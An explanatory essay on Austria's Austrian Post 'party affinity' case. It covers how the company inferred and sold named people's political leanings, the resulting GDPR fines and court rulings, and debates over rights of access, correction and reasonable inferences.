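Austrian Post (Österreichische Post) delivers letters and has a licence to trade in addresses for advertising. From 2017 it calculated a "party affinity" for people on its lists, an estimate of how interested each would be in election advertising from five parties. It attached these estimates to people's names and addresses and sold some of them to political parties, whereas a pollster who simulates a city's residents usually publishes only totals.

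The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, describes the method:

1. Polling firms surveyed people anonymously about their interest in the parties' advertising and their age, education, income and place of residence.
2. The company divided the population into marketing groups.
3. For each group, it used the surveys and regional election results to estimate the probability of interest in each party's advertising.
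4. It assigned each named person to a group and gave them that group's ratings, from "very low" to "very high".

Only the survey respondents had expressed a preference, and because they did so anonymously, the company assigned even them their group's rating instead of their own answer. The ballot is secret, so the company couldn't check a named person's rating against their vote. It could use election results to find errors in its totals for a district, but not to identify the people it had rated wrongly.

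### The fine and the man who sued

Austria's data protection authority opened an investigation on 8 January 2019, after press reports about the sales. Five weeks later it found that Austrian Post had processed political opinions without explicit consent or any other legal basis, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019), a summary from the European Data Protection Board. The authority ordered the company to stop and fined it €18 million in October.

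The fine took almost seven years to settle. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* describes how the Federal Administrative Court ended the penalty proceedings and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision. In December 2024 the lower court set a fine of €16 million, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof reduced in June 2026 to €13 million, or about €6 for each of the roughly 2.2 million people profiled. The fine also covered the unlawful use of data on how often people received parcels.

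Meanwhile, one man had sued Austrian Post for €1,000 after it rated him, without his consent, as likely to be interested in advertising from the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ). According to the consumer association VKI (2023), he found being linked to the party insulting and shameful. He had already joined Austria's Robinson list, a register of people who don't want advertising, which kept the company from passing on his rating but didn't stop it from calculating one.

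The Austrian Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the company had acted unlawfully, but it was unsure about compensation because the lower courts had considered the man's distress too slight. It asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), which answered in May 2023 in case C-300/21. As the CJEU summarises in *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives a right to compensation only if an infringement caused the person damage. The damage doesn't have to be serious, and national courts decide how much it is worth. Spitzer and Perner (2023) remark in an Austrian law journal that judges will have to decide whether a minimal upset is no damage at all or damage that five euros would cover.

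According to Inforrm (2023), a legal blog, the Court did not directly address whether losing control of one's data is itself damage. It later accepted that even a brief loss of control can count if the person proves they suffered from it. Either way, the claim depends on harm to the person and not on whether the guess was wrong, so no court needed to find out how the man voted. Someone whom the company misjudged just as badly, but who never heard about it, would find it hard to prove distress.

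### When a guess is personal data

Austrian Post's main defence was that its ratings described anonymous marketing groups rather than individuals, and were at most a "conjecture" about any member. If such a conjecture counted as personal data, it argued, nobody could publish election results, because readers could use them to guess how a particular person had voted.

Suppose that 40% of the people in one marketing group are interested in a certain party's advertising, compared with 20% of the whole population. The company rates everyone in the group "high", including a woman called Helga. The 40% figure is a statistic, but by the reasoning of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, it becomes personal data when the company writes the resulting rating next to Helga's name. Election results are different because nobody has attached them to named voters.

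Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU Court had held in Nowak that information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The Federal Administrative Court found all three links here. The rating described a particular person, its purpose was to avoid wasting advertising on people who weren't interested, and it affected which advertising that person received. The rating counted as personal data whether or not it was accurate.

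That is the right result, because otherwise a company could avoid data-protection law by making inaccurate guesses. Mondaq's *Developments in Austrian Case Law* reports that the company also argued that the ratings weren't personal data because nobody can correct a probability. The result answers that argument too. Correcting a probability is difficult, but if that difficulty put a guess outside the law, the people least able to correct a mistake would also lose every other right over it.

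### When a guess is sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and certain other characteristics, except in listed circumstances such as explicit consent. Austrian Post argued that its ratings revealed nothing, since they weren't based on anything the people had said or done.

The Austrian Supreme Court rejected this in the FPÖ case because Article 9's prohibition is meant to protect people from discrimination, and an employer who dislikes a party can discriminate against a supposed supporter as easily as a real one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and added that a low rating is sensitive too, because rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude.

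In a later case, a woman asked Austrian Post for a copy of her data. The company's reply listed the probabilities that she belonged to various "milieus", groups of people with similar values and ways of life (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2024). It gave a 5.72% probability that she was conservative, 17.5% that she was middle-class mainstream, and 23.55% that she was "post-materialist", her main milieu. That main label therefore had about a 76% chance of being wrong. The Federal Administrative Court still held that it attributed a philosophical outlook to her, that of an open-minded social critic wary of globalisation. The company appealed and lost. It had argued that the probabilities described buildings instead of people, but it had combined them with a list of the residents' names.

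The EU Court also reads Article 9 broadly. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, a Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce his sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that indirectly discloses a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data. A partner's name is much stronger evidence than a marketing group, so that ruling didn't settle how to treat weak guesses. But in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

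Taken to its limit, this reading would make almost all data sensitive, since even a postcode or a first name is some evidence of religion or politics. The Austrian Supreme Court accepted that data doesn't become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from it. Helga's address is therefore not automatically sensitive, but a field headed "party affinity" is. This distinction works well when a company labels its guesses, but it is harder to apply when a model selects who receives leaflets using patterns that closely match a party, without any party being recorded.

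### Looking, objecting and correcting

A person can challenge a guess only if they know about it. The right of access entitles Helga to a copy of the data a company holds about her, and the woman in the milieu case used it to find out about her 23.55%. In another Austrian Post case, C-154/21, the EU Court held that people also have a right to know who a company has disclosed their data to, as Agence Europe reported. Without this second right, Helga could have the company delete the guess while a party that bought it kept using it.

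If Helga objects to a company using her data for direct marketing, the company must stop, and she doesn't have to give a reason or show that its guess about her is wrong. For other purposes, the right to object is weaker, because the company can continue if it has compelling grounds that override her interests.

Correction is harder. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and incomplete data completed. Three different things could be wrong with Helga's rating:

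| What is wrong | Who could notice | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The company has her date of birth wrong and put her in the wrong group | Helga | Correct the date and recalculate |
| The survey overstated her group's interest in the party | The company or an outside researcher | A better survey |
| The group figure is right, but Helga can't stand the party | Helga | Delete the rating, or replace it with her answer |

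The first is an ordinary factual error. The second affects everyone in the group, but none of them could discover it by looking at their own entry. The third is what most people mean when they say a guess about them is wrong, but the company has the best excuse for it. It can say that 40% of people like Helga really are interested, whatever she herself thinks.

But the company used that figure to estimate Helga's own leaning, and how good an estimate is depends on the evidence available. Before she says anything, 40% may be the best estimate anyone can make from her age and address. Once she says she can't stand the party, 40% is still accurate for her group but is no longer a sensible estimate for her. A company can therefore correct a probability by adding what the person says and estimating again.

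Whether data are accurate also depends on their purpose. In Nowak, which was about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU Court explained that a candidate can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers, because the script is an accurate record of what the candidate knew that day. Likewise, a table of average interest by group is accurate if its averages are correct. But the company sold its ratings as information about individuals, to tell parties whom to write to, so it can hardly defend Helga's rating on the ground that it accurately describes her neighbours.

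To correct the rating, however, Helga has to tell the company what she thinks of the party. The company would then hold her real political opinion instead of a poor guess, and she would have given up some of the privacy that Article 9 is supposed to protect. For sensitive matters, she would usually do better to ask for deletion, which doesn't require her to disclose her opinion. Correction makes more sense when she needs the company to hold some estimate, such as a credit score, because having none might count against her.

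### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data-protection law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. The law mostly governs how data is collected and used, and the EU Court had said that it is not meant to ensure accurate decisions. They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions.

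Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why its data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Austrian Post, for instance, would have had to explain why it was acceptable to infer someone's politics from their age, income and religion, and why a party should have the result. Reliability might have been the easiest part to explain, since its group averages could have been quite accurate.

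One objection to the proposal is that existing law was enough to stop Austrian Post, but it was enough because Article 9 of the GDPR covers political opinions. Article 9 would not have prohibited the company from guessing who was careless with money or likely to put up with bad service, though the company would still have needed a legal basis under the GDPR. The proposal would add most for guesses of this kind.

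A more serious objection is that "acceptable" has no agreed meaning, and companies would be the first to judge their own products. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), Austrian Post's data protection staff reviewed the ratings with the departments concerned, wrongly concluded that they weren't personal data, and so never asked whether they were sensitive. The court counted this review in the company's favour when it set the fine, but still found gross negligence. If the company had been required to write a justification, it might have made the same mistake there, unless a regulator had to read the document before the sales began.

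The proposal could also encourage companies to collect more data, because the best way to prove that guesses about politics are reliable is to compare them with people's real opinions, which the company would first have to obtain. However carefully the company worked out the 40%, all 600 uninterested people in Helga's group would still have the wrong rating, though the right to challenge an inference would help those who used it.

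Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets and other interests. Free expression is one of them. People infer things about each other all the time, and a journalist who concludes from a minister's votes that she is becoming more right-wing shouldn't have to file a justification first. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences would exclude some of these cases, but a journalist's inference can damage a reputation, so the right would also need an exception for journalism.

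The proposal's best feature is that it puts the burden on the company before the company uses the guess, when nobody else knows the guess exists. Companies would need examples and rulings from regulators before they could apply the proposal's tests of acceptability with any confidence.

### Explanations and proposed changes

The EU Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but just sending her a formula would not. If the agency claims that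 the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

Such an explanation could tell Helga that she would have been rated "low" if she had been ten years younger. That would reveal an error in her recorded date of birth, and might show her that the company relied on something she considered unfair. It wouldn't show that she differed from her group, though she already knew that. This right also covers only automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Being refused a contract can qualify, but receiving a party's leaflet probably doesn't.

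In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the special protection of Article 9 to data that "directly" reveals a sensitive characteristic, which would probably have excluded Austrian Post's ratings. The Commission dropped that change before publication, but several others could affect inferences. Under one of them, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. This would not help Austrian Post, which had the names, but a firm that bought ratings under code numbers might not be covered by the rules.

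The proposals would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, and would let developers keep some leftover sensitive data in AI systems, with safeguards. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities strongly urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data. None of these changes could take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text.

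### Who looks, and who objects

Showing people the guess could reveal errors, since Helga knows better than anyone what she thinks of the party, but few people look. According to the law firm SMP (2023), about 2,000 of the 2.2 million people affected, or one in 1,100, registered with a claims platform, and the company agreed to pay up to €2.7 million, roughly €1,350 each. Although the case had been in the news, the others may have heard nothing about it, disliked the paperwork or not cared, so their silence is no evidence that the guesses about them were right.

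Finding out what data Austrian Post holds also takes effort. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported that the company's records held more than 40 pieces of data besides a person's name, address, age and gender. In 2021 the regulator fined the company another €9.5 million, mainly because it didn't accept inquiries about personal data by e-mail, according to Post & Parcel's *Austrian Data Protection Authority impose fine of EUR 9.5 million*. The company said people could inquire by post, through a web form or through its customer service centre, and that it would appeal. People who know their rights, have time and write official letters easily are more likely to get through this process than people who struggle with German or don't know that the company sells data.

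Those who do look won't object to every mistake at the same rate. Suppose the company links 1,000 people to party A and 1,000 to party B, and is wrong about 400 in each group. One in 20 of the misjudged people looks, so 20 in each group see the mistake. If half of them object to being linked to A because they find it embarrassing, and a tenth object to being linked to B, the company gets ten complaints about A and two about B. It would conclude that its guesses about A were wrong five times as often, although the error rates were the same.

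Some people will object to the company's guess about their party leaning because it is right. A teacher who hides her support for a party from her colleagues has more reason to want the guess deleted than someone wrongly linked to a party she doesn't mind. An objection is a good reason to stop using the guess, but weak evidence that the guess was wrong.

To measure its errors, the company would have to ask a random sample of people, with their consent, for their views before showing them its guesses. Seeing a guess first might influence their answers. An independent statistician could compare the answers with the guesses and give the company only the error rate for each group, so that it never received anyone's real opinion.

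Showing Helga her rating is still worthwhile because she can have it deleted. The other 599 people with the same wrong rating benefit only if her objection leads someone to check the whole group.
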